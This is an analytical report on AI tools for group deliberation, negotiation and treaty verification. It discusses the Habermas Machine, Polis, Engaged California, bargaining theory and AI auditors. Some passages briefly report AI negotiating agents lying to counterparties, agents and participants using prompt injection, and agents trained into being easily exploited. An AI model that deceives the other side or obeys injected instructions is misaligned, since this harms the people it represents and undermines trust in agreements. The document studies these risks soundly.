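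Virtues such as humility are still worth measuring separately, because an accurate model may lack them. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. The model that did best when the right answer was among the options scored 83 per cent on those questions, but it chose "none of the above" only 35 per cent of the time when that was correct. A moral adviser with the same habit would confidently choose a theory even when all the options were bad. Developers may also train their models to pass popular tests, so Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time.

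### What success in mathematics implies

Liu and colleagues cite the AI solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Problem that OpenAI reported in September 2026. That November, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Problem. These results show that AI can sustain long, original chains of abstract reasoning, so a lack of reasoning power is probably not what holds it back in philosophy. The parts of philosophy closest to mathematics, such as logic and formal decision theory, should benefit soon.

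Software can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas and learn from the few that work. Software can also check the logic of a philosophical argument, but not whether its premises are true. For example, average utilitarianism holds that the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. It follows that adding people in agony to a world would improve it, provided that everyone already there was in even worse agony. Most philosophers reject the theory because they find this conclusion absurd. A proof-checker can verify that the conclusion follows from the theory, but not that they are right to reject it.

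Progress in mathematics could therefore widen the gap Dai worries about. Training AI to produce proofs also speeds up programming and engineering, so people may have to decide what to do with powerful new technologies before AI is any better at helping them choose.

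## Can AI help large groups deliberate and find common ground?

Nobody can prove what a country owes to digital minds or how governments should divide up other star systems, but people can still look for answers that most of them accept. Discussion helps, though it usually works best in small groups. AI mediators have helped groups of five to agree. AI tools have also sorted the opinions of thousands of people, but a discussion in which thousands exchange arguments is still mostly a proposal.

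### Why good deliberation stays small

Residents of Fort Collins, Colorado, had argued for years over the 165-acre site of a demolished stadium. *Democracy in Practice* (Lukensmeyer, 2026) describes how the city council handed the question to twenty residents picked by lottery. The process took a lot of work for such a small group and a single piece of land. The residents spent thirty hours over two weekends listening to experts and talking with the help of trained facilitators, while the city paid them a stipend and covered their childcare. They proposed a mix of recreation, restored habitat and cultural space that none of the interest groups had thought of, and voters later endorsed it.

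The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies face a trilemma. They can rarely include everyone, give people equal influence and have them think the issue through all at once. An election includes everyone on equal terms but doesn't require voters to discuss anything. A citizens' assembly provides equality and discussion but leaves out almost everyone. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) considers whether AI could ease this trade-off.

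Much of a facilitator's work is listening, summarising and drafting, which AI can do for many people at once. Forethought has sketched a "fast facilitation" tool for groups of 3 to 300. An AI system would read the background documents and talk briefly and privately with each member at a time that suited them. It would use these conversations to map the main considerations and disagreements, do any missing research, and identify whose knowledge was most likely to change this map. It would then propose a next step, collect complaints and revise the proposal, with more rounds for more important decisions.

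Forethought thinks using AI to help large groups deliberate is fairly feasible, though it is unsure whether current models can accurately map an ongoing discussion. It suggests developers could start with meeting preparation, since people may be uneasy about handing decisions to AI.

### Inside the Habermas Machine

The best-known test of AI mediation is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2024. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It runs on Chinchilla, a language model that is now several generations old, so the experiments show what was possible then and not what AI can do today. It works like this:

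1. About five people receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each spends five minutes privately writing a short paragraph with their opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, which learnt from earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the best drafts. In the experiments, the members then ranked several drafts themselves, and the same rule chose the winner.
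5. Each member privately criticises the winning statement.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group votes again.

The voting rule, known as the Schulze method, compares the drafts two at a time. Suppose the system predicts these rankings for three drafts:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Lower the age to 16 | Try it in local elections | Keep it at 18 |
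| Two people | Keep it at 18 | Try it in local elections | Lower the age to 16 |
| One person | Try it in local elections | Lower the age to 16 | Keep it at 18 |

Only one of the five people ranks the local trial first, but it beats both alternatives because three prefer it to lowering the age everywhere and three prefer it to keeping the age at 18. If no draft beats all the others, the method compares the strongest chains of victories between them. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when a model writes dozens of drafts.

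### What the experiments found

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 UK adults, most of them recruited online. To compare it with human mediation, they formed 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI statement 56 per cent of the time and the human one 44 per cent.

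That is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The AI statements were also about a fifth longer, though people still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view. The AI had a larger advantage in speed, taking seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

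Mediation also changed some minds. The researchers measured "group agreement" as the gap between the shares of people on each side, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge, so some part of the mediation mattered. That part may not have been the AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won.

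The team then repeated the exercise with 200 people who matched the British population on age, ethnicity, class and other traits. They met online in small groups for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine issues. On five issues, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that bias in the AI statements had caused these shifts.

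However, the participants heard no expert testimony, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. A group that starts with a shared misconception could therefore end up agreeing on it more firmly. The experiments show that AI can help people find common ground, but they did not test whether the views people agreed on were well founded.

### Mapping opinions with Polis

Opinion-mapping platforms reach far more people because each participant has less to do. On Polis, the best-known platform, participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They cannot reply to one another, so they have little to gain from provoking each other. The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, places people who vote alike near each other on a map, and then divides the map into clusters.

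It can then look for statements that every cluster supports. For each statement, Polis estimates the chance that a member of each cluster would agree, and multiplies the estimates together. (It adds one imaginary vote on each side so that a handful of real votes cannot count for too much.) Suppose 120 people form one cluster of 100 and another of 20:

| | Large cluster | Small cluster | Overall support | Cross-cluster score |
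|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90 of 100 agree | 2 of 20 agree | 77% | 0.12 |
| Statement B | 70 of 100 agree | 14 of 20 agree | 70% | 0.47 |

Statement A would win a simple vote, but B scores much higher because both clusters like it. Community Notes similarly rewards agreement across divides. Tessler and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that Polis works with separate statements and votes, so it may miss the reasoning behind them.

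One of the largest recent uses was in Warren County, Kentucky, which expects its population to grow by more than half by 2050. In early 2025, residents spent a month on Polis discussing the future of the area around Bowling Green, the county's main city. According to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), nearly 8,000 people, about 5 per cent of the population, contributed some 4,000 ideas and more than a million votes. The average participant voted on roughly 125 ideas, or 3 per cent of the total, so the software had to place people on its map from a small sample of their views.

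Jigsaw, a technology unit within Google, then used an AI tool called Sensemaker to sort the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Lukensmeyer says the tool identified local concerns that generic software would have missed, such as the wish not to become another Nashville. Eight groups of volunteers combined the results with their own discussions, and in April 2026 the county's governing body received nine priorities, including childcare, riverfront development and new approaches to housing.

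The votes informed the plan, but their effect is hard to isolate. The volunteers were already working on most of these subjects, and many of the priorities are broad enough that they might have appeared without the votes. The priorities are also recommendations, which the county has not yet turned into budgets and building permits.

### Bland statements and lost minorities

A draft can win by being everyone's second choice. In a group of five, the result may be a useful compromise, such as the local trial above. Tessler and colleagues worry that in very large groups the winner could be a short, bland statement with little substance.

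A national project gives some support to this worry. The Napolitan Institute (2025) and Jigsaw asked more than 2,400 Americans, from every congressional district, about freedom and equality. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* explains that people answered in their own words and then voted on propositions that AI had drawn from their conversations. Power 107's *AI polling* quotes one of the resulting statements, that the law should apply to everyone in the same way. Few people would object to that, but it would not help a legislator write a law. The statement is vague partly because a question about freedom in general invites a general answer.

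Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the AI would look for common ground at each table. It would then do the same for groups of ten tables, and finally for the ten groups. Residents could read the statement at every level and see where their view was lost. This would make the process easier to check, but the result might still be bland, because each layer adds another round of compromise. A view that one person in ten holds might have a single supporter at each table and disappear before the second layer.

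The Habermas Machine represented minority views well in small groups. On average, 29 per cent of a divided group held the minority view, and an analysis of the text found that the machine's first statements gave that view a weight of 29 per cent. Its weight rose to 36 per cent after the round of criticism. Participants' opinions still tended to move towards the majority view.

Ordinary AI summaries have done worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions and had several language models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. The order in which a model receives the opinions can also change its summary, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026). The Habermas Machine probably does better because it predicts each person's ranking separately and gives everyone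 an equal vote, whereas a chatbot given a set of comments has no such rule. Its criticism round also lets the minority object before the group finishes.

These protections depend on accurate predictions. Language models may misjudge people who write in non-standard English or another language, and nobody can easily check whether a summary of a thousand opinions includes some that the AI invented. Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants what the system predicts about them so they can correct any mistakes.

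Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. The Habermas Machine's designers reply that a group statement can record a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. But the system learns to write statements that people endorse, so it will describe a disagreement honestly only if people endorse honest descriptions. Its users also never talk to one another, which spares them social pressure but gives them little chance to build trust.

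### Fake participants and AI stand-ins

A participant could try to sway the result by lying or by hiding instructions to the AI in a comment (prompt injection). Forethought thinks it may be enough to publish the inputs so that others can look for abuse. Ranked voting also helps, because someone who dislikes a draft can only rank it last, whereas adding up scores would reward exaggeration. This protection is incomplete in the Habermas Machine, because the system predicts rankings from what people write, and they can write something more extreme than they believe.

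A 2026 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment argues that AI-assisted deliberation loses its justification if the comments do not come from real people, and calls for ways to verify that they do. AI agents can affect a group even when they are openly present. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that a small proportion of agents sped up agreement without changing what the group agreed on. It recommends keeping the proportion low wherever people are supposed to set their own norms, because outsiders may be unable to tell when agents have shifted a consensus.

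Some researchers want to use AI participants on purpose. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI has made mediators faster but has not reduced the work for participants, who must still read, write and come back. Its solution is to give each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) studies how to train such representatives for the kind of consensus-finding the Habermas Machine does.

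This would save time but give up much of the benefit. In the British experiments, groups became less divided because their members read a statement, criticised it and sometimes changed their minds. If a representative does this instead, the person it represents may learn nothing and so see no reason to accept the compromise.

The case for AI stand-ins is stronger when they speak for people who would otherwise have no voice. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Their tool transcribed the conversation live and offered comments from the viewpoint of absent groups. Students and facilitators said it raised perspectives they had not considered, but some comments were too general. They also worried about relying on AI to imagine other people's views. The same method could in principle represent future generations, though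 nobody could ask them whether it did so well.

### From agreement to decisions

The Fort Collins assembly mattered because the council put the assembly's plan on the ballot. An AI-written consensus has no authority of its own, and the public may not want to give it any. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. They had not seen what an AI mediator would write. The British participants knew that an algorithm had written their group statements and often endorsed them anyway, but they had already agreed to take part.

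California has made the most direct attempt to use these methods for AI policy. In May 2026 the state opened its online deliberation programme, Engaged California, to every resident. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026) set out two phases. Residents would first describe how AI was affecting their work and suggest what the state should do, and a smaller group reflecting the workforce would then discuss the ideas live. AI's role was to help staff search, sort and synthesise the comments, according to Government Technology.

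An earlier round, on recovery from the Los Angeles fires, had shown that people can be left out before AI processes any comments. Lukensmeyer reports that residents without reliable internet were under-represented. Participants could comment in eight languages, but the platform did not translate their comments, so they often could not read what others wrote. Current AI could easily fix the lack of translation, but not the under-representation.

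The results on AI came out on 13 October. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies answer for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The state has made only a weak commitment to act on the recommendations, saying they will "help guide" policy.

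On 18 September, more than three weeks before the public report, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new AI safety plans (Kuang, 2026). Officials may have seen early findings, but the published ones came too late to shape this important decision. The findings could still affect jobs policy, because the California Governor's Office (2026) had said in May that they would inform work under a separate order on AI and employment.

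Elsewhere, public deliberation about AI has mostly produced advice or calls for more deliberation. A Swiss citizens' assembly, which met without using AI, opposed letting AI make decisions in people's place (EPFL, 2025). In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended that the government set up a citizens' assembly on AI (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

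There is no clear sign yet that any of these exercises has changed a consequential decision about AI. Their influence would be easier to judge if governments had to say what they did with the results. According to a California Legislature analysis, a state bill, AB 2103, would require a report on each Engaged California deliberation, including what officials had done about the previous year's recommendations.

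## Can AI help rivals negotiate and keep agreements?

AI companies or governments in a race have more to lose by saying what they want than citizens discussing a stadium site do. They may get better terms by bluffing, and any of them could sign an agreement and then break it. AI agents can already bargain about as well as trained people, at least in business-school exercises. But mathematical results limit what even a perfect negotiator could achieve, and most of the tools that would let rivals check on each other exist only as designs.

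### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) tries to explain why wars happen when their costs mean there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. War would cost each $20 and give each an even chance of winning everything, so it is worth $30 to each (0.5 × 100 − 20). Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both. In general, if the first state would win with probability p, and war costs the two sides c₁ and c₂ as shares of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives the first state a share of the prize between p − c₁ and p + c₂.

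A race to build superintelligence has a similar structure. The $20 corresponds to the expected harm from accidents caused by rushing, and two evenly matched developers should agree to slow down and share the proceeds. Fearon identifies two main reasons rational parties might fail to reach such an agreement.

One is private information. Suppose each developer believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Each then values the race at $60, and no division of $100 gives both that much. With these costs, a deal is possible only if the developers' estimates of their own chances add up to less than 140 per cent. They could compare notes on their models and chips, but each would want to exaggerate to get better terms, so neither would believe the other. This is why Fearon blames the incentive to mislead as well as ignorance. Each side must then gamble on how much to offer. Powell (2006) points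 out that a more generous offer is more likely to avert war but leaves less for the side that makes it.

The other reason is that the parties may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Two governments might agree on a fair split and still know that whichever built superintelligence first could ignore the agreement. A government that was falling behind might therefore attack while it still could. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both problems, but especially this one, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has superintelligence.

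Fearon also considers disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne, but finds this explanation weaker because states can usually offer money or concessions on other issues. A useful tool would therefore have to help rivals reveal hidden facts in a way the other side believes, or make cheating unprofitable.

### A delegate for each side and a mediator between them

Forethought's design for automated negotiation, which it suggests trying first on an office thermostat, mainly addresses the first problem. The parties' AI delegates bargain through a neutral mediator that can take confidential information into account, such as how far a company has fallen behind schedule, without revealing it. Before the talks, each delegate reads the background documents and asks its party about the priorities it is least sure of. During the talks, the delegate checks with its party if something important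 comes up and it can't predict what the party would want.

A trusted third party would run the mediator. For the most sensitive talks, Forethought suggests a cryptographically secure system whose code anyone can inspect. Developers would train the delegates to get good results for their own side. They would train the mediator to help every side while giving each as little reason as possible to lie.

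AI could help negotiators just by searching through possible agreements. A treaty on AI development might cover six issues, such as chip numbers, safety tests and inspections. With five options for each issue, there are 15,625 possible treaties, and human diplomats would discuss only a few of them. 80,000 Hours imagines a tool that simulates thousands of hours of negotiation before it proposes anything.

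Secrecy also keeps a rival from finding out that a party has told the mediator it would accept a low price. But it doesn't give the party a reason to tell the mediator the truth.

### What no mediator can guarantee

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item, and whose possible values overlap. They proved that if either can walk away and no outsider subsidises the deal, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens.

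The theorem covers AI mediators too. For any bargaining procedure, a mediator could ask both parties for their true values in confidence, work out how each would have bargained, and impose the same result. Economists call this the revelation principle, and because of it, the theorem already allows for a neutral mediator that keeps secrets perfectly.

Suppose one AI company (the buyer) offers to pay a rival (the seller) to postpone a risky training run. The delay would cost the seller c and is worth v to the buyer. Each amount, in billions of dollars, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both companies name a price at the same time. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's asking price, the buyer pays the average of the two and the seller postpones the run.

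Honesty doesn't pay under this rule. If the seller asks for slightly more, it gains half of the increase on every deal that still happens, but it loses the deals where the offer only just met its price. In the equilibrium that economists usually study, the buyer's offers are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. The seller's best asking price, a, balances the gain against the loss when a − c = ½(3/4 − a), which gives:

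seller's asking price = 2c/3 + 1/4

The same reasoning for the buyer gives:

buyer's offer = 2v/3 + 1/12

The offer reaches the asking price only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, so some worthwhile deals fail:

| Cost to seller | Value to buyer | Asking price | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30bn | $0.90bn | $0.45bn | $0.68bn | Deal at $0.57bn |
| $0.40bn | $0.60bn | $0.52bn | $0.48bn | No deal, although one would have gained $0.20bn |
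| $0.60bn | $0.40bn | $0.65bn | $0.35bn | No deal, and none was worthwhile |

A deal is worthwhile half the time, but the companies reach one in only 9/32 of cases, or 28 per cent. They miss the deals with the smallest gains, so their average gain is still 84 per cent of what is possible (9/64 compared with 1/6). Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this case. To secure every worthwhile deal, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average, which is as much as the entire possible gain.

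The loss can be larger with other distributions of values. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that it can be kept to at most half the possible gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

The 16 per cent loss is measured only against what the two companies stand to gain. If the training run might cause a catastrophe, postponing it also benefits everyone else, so a deal that barely interests the companies could be the most important one for the world. Governments and donors therefore have a reason to provide the subsidy that the theorem rules out.

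AI could also weaken the theorem's other assumptions. If a trusted system could confirm from a rival's accounts what a delay would cost that rival, the cost would no longer be private. Talks that cover many issues give each side more chances to concede what it cares about least, though private information still makes agreement harder. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) includes international agreements among the negotiations with this mix of linked issues. Cheaper negotiation would also make small deals worth pursuing.

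However, no audit can confirm how badly a president wants to win. More capable delegates wouldn't remove the problem either, because the theorem already assumes that both sides bargain perfectly. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator, and hopes for designs in which this is rare or the parties can't tell when it would work. The second hope seems unrealistic to me if each party has an excellent AI strategist.

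Negotiating early can help more. If two rivals each own half of an asset and neither knows who values it more, each can state a value, and the one who states the higher value buys the other's half for a third of that value. With the same evenly spread values as above, this rule ensures that the asset always goes to whoever values it more. Neither rival knows whether it will buy or sell, so overstating risks paying too much and understating risks selling for too little. Rivals who agree on how to divide the gains from AI before anyone is clearly ahead might benefit similarly.

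### How well AI agents bargain

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with business students who had just taken a negotiation course. In a job negotiation over several issues, pairs of students achieved 87 per cent of the largest possible joint gain, pairs of GPT-5 agents 96 per cent, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80 per cent. The Claude pairs reached 90 per cent with a scaffold that tracked the other side's priorities and planned each round. Some models also lied often, at rates of about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 34 per cent for GPT-5.2. Companies have since released much stronger models than those tested.

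An AI agent can know what the other side wants and still negotiate poorly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents accurately inferred the other side's preferences but often made concessions without getting anything in return. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers.

People may also limit the benefits of AI negotiators by keeping control of each move. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on their plans, and one with a delegate that acted for them. Groups with access to delegates captured about 8 percentage points more of the possible gain than groups without AI, while the adviser and the coach made little difference. Players often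 changed the adviser's suggestions or ignored them, choosing cautious, even-looking swaps instead. Yet 44 per cent preferred the adviser and only 19 per cent the delegate. The delegates' advantage was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, and the one-minute limit on each turn left players little time to consider advice. If the result holds, governments that insist on approving every move would lose much of what AI negotiators offer.

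### When one side has the better agent

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model without knowing it. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The stronger model sold one broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model got $38 from the same buyer.

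The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, average ratings were 4.05 for the stronger model's deals and 4.06 for the weaker model's. A small country negotiating with a superpower through a weaker agent could likewise sign a bad treaty and think it fair.

Exploitation can be far more extreme. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 games in which one AI agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as it could, while another tried to talk it into giving money away. Which agent held the money explained 47 per cent of the variation in how much changed hands, while which agent asked for it explained 2 per cent. With the most extreme agents left out, the figures were 22 and 4 per cent.

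Training could make an agent much harder or easier to exploit. Teaching one small model to imitate agents that never lost cut its losses from 95 to 1 per cent. But after the researchers trained another small model on 8,000 persuasive conversations that contained almost no refusals, the share it gave away rose from 12 to 84 per cent. A company that trained its delegate only to persuade might therefore make it easy to exploit. Standard safety tests would miss this, because they check whether a model refuses harmful requests and these requests were harmless.

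An agent that resists pressure may also lose good deals. In a meeting-scheduling exercise in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 83 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's negotiations ended without a deal when the other agent tried coercion. In about 120,000 negotiations that Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran for *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), warm agents reached more deals but got less from each one. The agents followed instructions written by 253 people, and some agents used prompt injection against the other side. Vulnerability to prompt injection would be a serious weakness in arms talks.

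Rivals also have to keep the deals they reach. In the conquest game used in *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), AI agents followed through on about 70 per cent of their deals and human players on about 65 per cent. Neither rate would be good enough for a treaty to pause AI development, so the parties would need a way to detect cheating.

### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Two AI companies might agree not to train any model above a certain size. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would open its files to a competitor. Forethought suggests that they jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the exact question it should answer. The auditor would read one company's computing logs, contracts and messages, and ask for anything that seemed to be missing. Its report would answer the question and state how complete its access had been and whether anyone had tried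 to mislead it. Both companies would get the report, and the auditor's operator would then delete the data. This would protect trade secrets more reliably than asking a human inspector to forget them.

This is an example of structured transparency, which means arranging access so that people learn only the facts they need. Forethought suggests that AI could check whether anyone was building extremely destructive weapons, and do so without the loss of privacy that surveillance usually involves.

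The same approach could let the public check on governments. An AI system in a sealed environment would compare an agency's internal records with its public statements and report any mismatch. Forethought suggests this might prevent scandals like the one at Britain's Post Office, in which faults in the Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions.

Forethought thinks AI can already do the basic comparison fairly reliably, but considers confidential verification between rivals the hardest of the six technologies it describes. Each company would need proof that the auditor was running the agreed program and could not secretly keep data or send it out. The most ambitious versions would need hardware that could provide this proof. The auditor would also have to recognise forged records, and perhaps an entire fake computer system. Forethought proposes building prototypes that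 try to detect such fakes.

An AI system that read every file perfectly could still miss a data centre that a company had left out of its files, so a treaty would also need physical evidence, such as inspection results or electricity use. False alarms are another problem. If a system wrongly flagged one record in a thousand, a million records would produce 1,000 false accusations, any of which might anger a government enough to leave the treaty. Forethought suggests starting with easier cases, such as checking that a law firm has withheld only the documents it may legally keep private.

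### Settling disputes and punishing cheats

The companies might also disagree about what they had promised. If they had agreed to pause until safety tests were "adequate", someone would have to decide what "adequate" meant. Forethought's AI arbitrator would confirm its interpretation of the contract with both sides before they signed. In a dispute, it would gather records, interview the parties, simulate a debate between reasonable views, and explain its decision. It could also release money the parties had deposited in advance. Either side could pay a small fee for a deeper AI review or a larger fee for human auditors, and could ultimately go to court.

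Forethought says existing models can do basic versions of most of this. But they may lack the judgement for high-stakes cases, can't reliably weigh conflicting digital evidence about real-world events, and can't prove that they are neutral. Courts would also have to recognise the models' decisions. A cautious test would be to run an AI arbitrator alongside a human one and compare their decisions, while only the human's decisions were binding.

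Deposits solve the commitment problem only when the gain from cheating is limited. If cheating would earn a company $1 billion and the auditor would catch it 90 per cent of the time, a deposit of just over $1.1 billion would make cheating unprofitable on average. No deposit would deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it too powerful for anyone to punish. In that case, the auditor must detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

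### Cartels, coups and extortion

The obstacles that Fearon described also hold back criminals. Companies that fix prices can't easily see each other's secret discounts, and no court will enforce their agreement, but a confidential auditor could check that every member of the cartel charged the agreed price. Officers planning a coup don't know which colleagues would join them, and asking the wrong one could get them arrested. Forethought has also sketched "background networking", in which AI helpers learn what people privately want and look for others with matching aims. This could help a shy person find a chess club, but it could also help disloyal generals find each other.

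Forethought warns that AI companies could use such tools to collude against the rest of society, and that small groups with clear interests already organise more easily than the public does. Better coordination might help the public resist such groups. Price-fixing takes only an ordinary desire for profit, so the rarity of malice, which 80,000 Hours counts on, offers little protection against cartels.

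Another danger of commitment tools is that they make threats believable as well as promises. A government might doubt that its rival would wreck its power grid over a trade dispute, since retaliation would hurt both. It would have little reason to doubt the threat if the rival had handed the decision to software that nobody could switch off. Forethought fears that people will race to extort others with such threats, and that they will commit themselves before they know enough to choose well. For example, two governments could bind their successors to a division of other star systems that both sides later regretted, and a stronger commitment tool would make the mistake harder to undo.

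### Can developers build only the safer versions?

Forethought proposes in reply to speed up only "defence-favoured" versions, which protect people more than they help anyone attack them. It argues that the AI transition may be very hard to manage without better coordination, and that other people will almost certainly build these tools anyway, with less care. It also thinks some versions are hard to misuse, such as facilitation that everyone can observe. Another is "charter tech", which looks for loopholes in constitutions and company rules, but this is safe only if access is wide, because a plotter could use it to find a loophole to exploit. Forethought isn't confident about which versions are best and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else.

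The safest tools are the open ones, but rivals in an AI race most need confidential ones. Even knowing the terms of a deal isn't enough to judge whether it is harmful, because a company that pays another to postpone a training run may be preventing a disaster or keeping a competing product off the market.

A better test might be whether the parties are willing to publish their agreement. Developers could design auditors and arbitrators that keep the evidence secret but refuse to enforce secret terms. Publication would thwart a cartel or a coup plot but not a treaty that limits training runs. Developers could also give every commitment an expiry date and refuse to automate threats. These rules would prevent some good deals, since secret terms have sometimes helped avert wars. For example, President Kennedy's private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey helped end the Cuban missile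 crisis.

Such rules would bind only the developers who adopted them. Anyone with a capable AI model can already build a negotiating agent, so careful developers have little control over these agents. They may have more influence over tools for confidential verification, which Forethought expects to require large upfront investment with weak commercial incentives. If governments and philanthropists provide most of that investment, they can demand published terms before anyone uses the tools.

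## Can these tools be built sooner than the market would build them?

The longtermist case for funding these tools depends on how much sooner the funding would make them available. If a donor pays for a treaty-verification system that a company would have released a month later, the donor has gained one month. Forethought finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important tool forward by decades. It thinks the most profitable or fashionable tools might arrive only weeks or months sooner, but that a gain of many months or even years is possible for tools that companies neglect.

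People often take years to build something after they have worked out how. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mRNA vaccines, which did not arrive until late 2020 even though researchers had proven the underlying technology by the mid-2000s. But a vaccine needs a disease to target and trials on thousands of people, so software probably has less delay to remove.

### Four ways to bring a tool forward

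Forethought suggests working on data and evaluations, scaffolds, the allocation of computing power, and barriers to adoption.

Good training data for judgement is scarce. Someone who wants a tool that helps leaders avoid big mistakes could collect examples of past mistakes. Researchers could save the working notes and conversations they usually discard, so that later models can learn how people do research as well as how they write it up. Benchmarks also help, because developers compete on them and can use them to train models automatically. But a benchmark can lead developers to optimize for the wrong thing. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of eleven Metaculus analyses, one experiment tuned a bot's prompt to match the Metaculus community's forecasts. In live forecasting, the tuned bot averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the untuned bot.

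Scaffolds and extra training improve the performance of existing models. The forecasting startup Mantic trained one of OpenAI's open models further on forecasting, which raised its score on past questions from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The next generation of models may make such work obsolete. Forethought thinks the work can still be worthwhile if the improvement comes at a critical time, or if it helps developers produce better training data sooner.

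Computing power will matter more as AI takes over research, because whoever controls it will decide which problems the AI systems work on. Advocates could persuade companies and governments to set some aside for negotiation tools, for example. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden also argues that teams inside the AI companies should build some of the tools. Those teams could use unreleased models, and their colleagues are among the people whose decisions most need to be well informed.

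A tool that works may go unused for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a foreign ministry might refuse to enter its plans into a forecasting tool until somebody builds a version that keeps them private. In that case, a privacy engineer could do more to get the tool used than another AI researcher could.

### Why a few months could matter

Small speed-ups are most valuable when they change which of two technologies arrives first. Suppose people expect a verification tool six months after the dangerous capability it guards against. They are unsure about the gap, with a standard deviation of 12 months. If the gap follows a normal distribution, the chance that the tool comes first is:

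chance = Φ((s − g) / 12)

Here g is the expected delay in months, s is the speed-up, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Without any effort, the chance is Φ(−0.5), or 31 per cent. The table adds two other tools for comparison. All these numbers are invented.

| When people expect the tool | No speed-up | One month sooner | Nine months sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months after the danger | 2% | 3% | 11% |
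| 6 months after the danger | 31% | 34% | 60% |
| 12 months before the danger | 84% | 86% | 96% |

A nine-month speed-up turns the close race from a probable loss into a probable win. A one-month speed-up raises the chance of winning by three percentage points, which could still justify a lot of spending if the danger is an existential catastrophe. Both speed-ups help less when the tool would otherwise arrive very late or comfortably early, so donors need some idea of which races are close.

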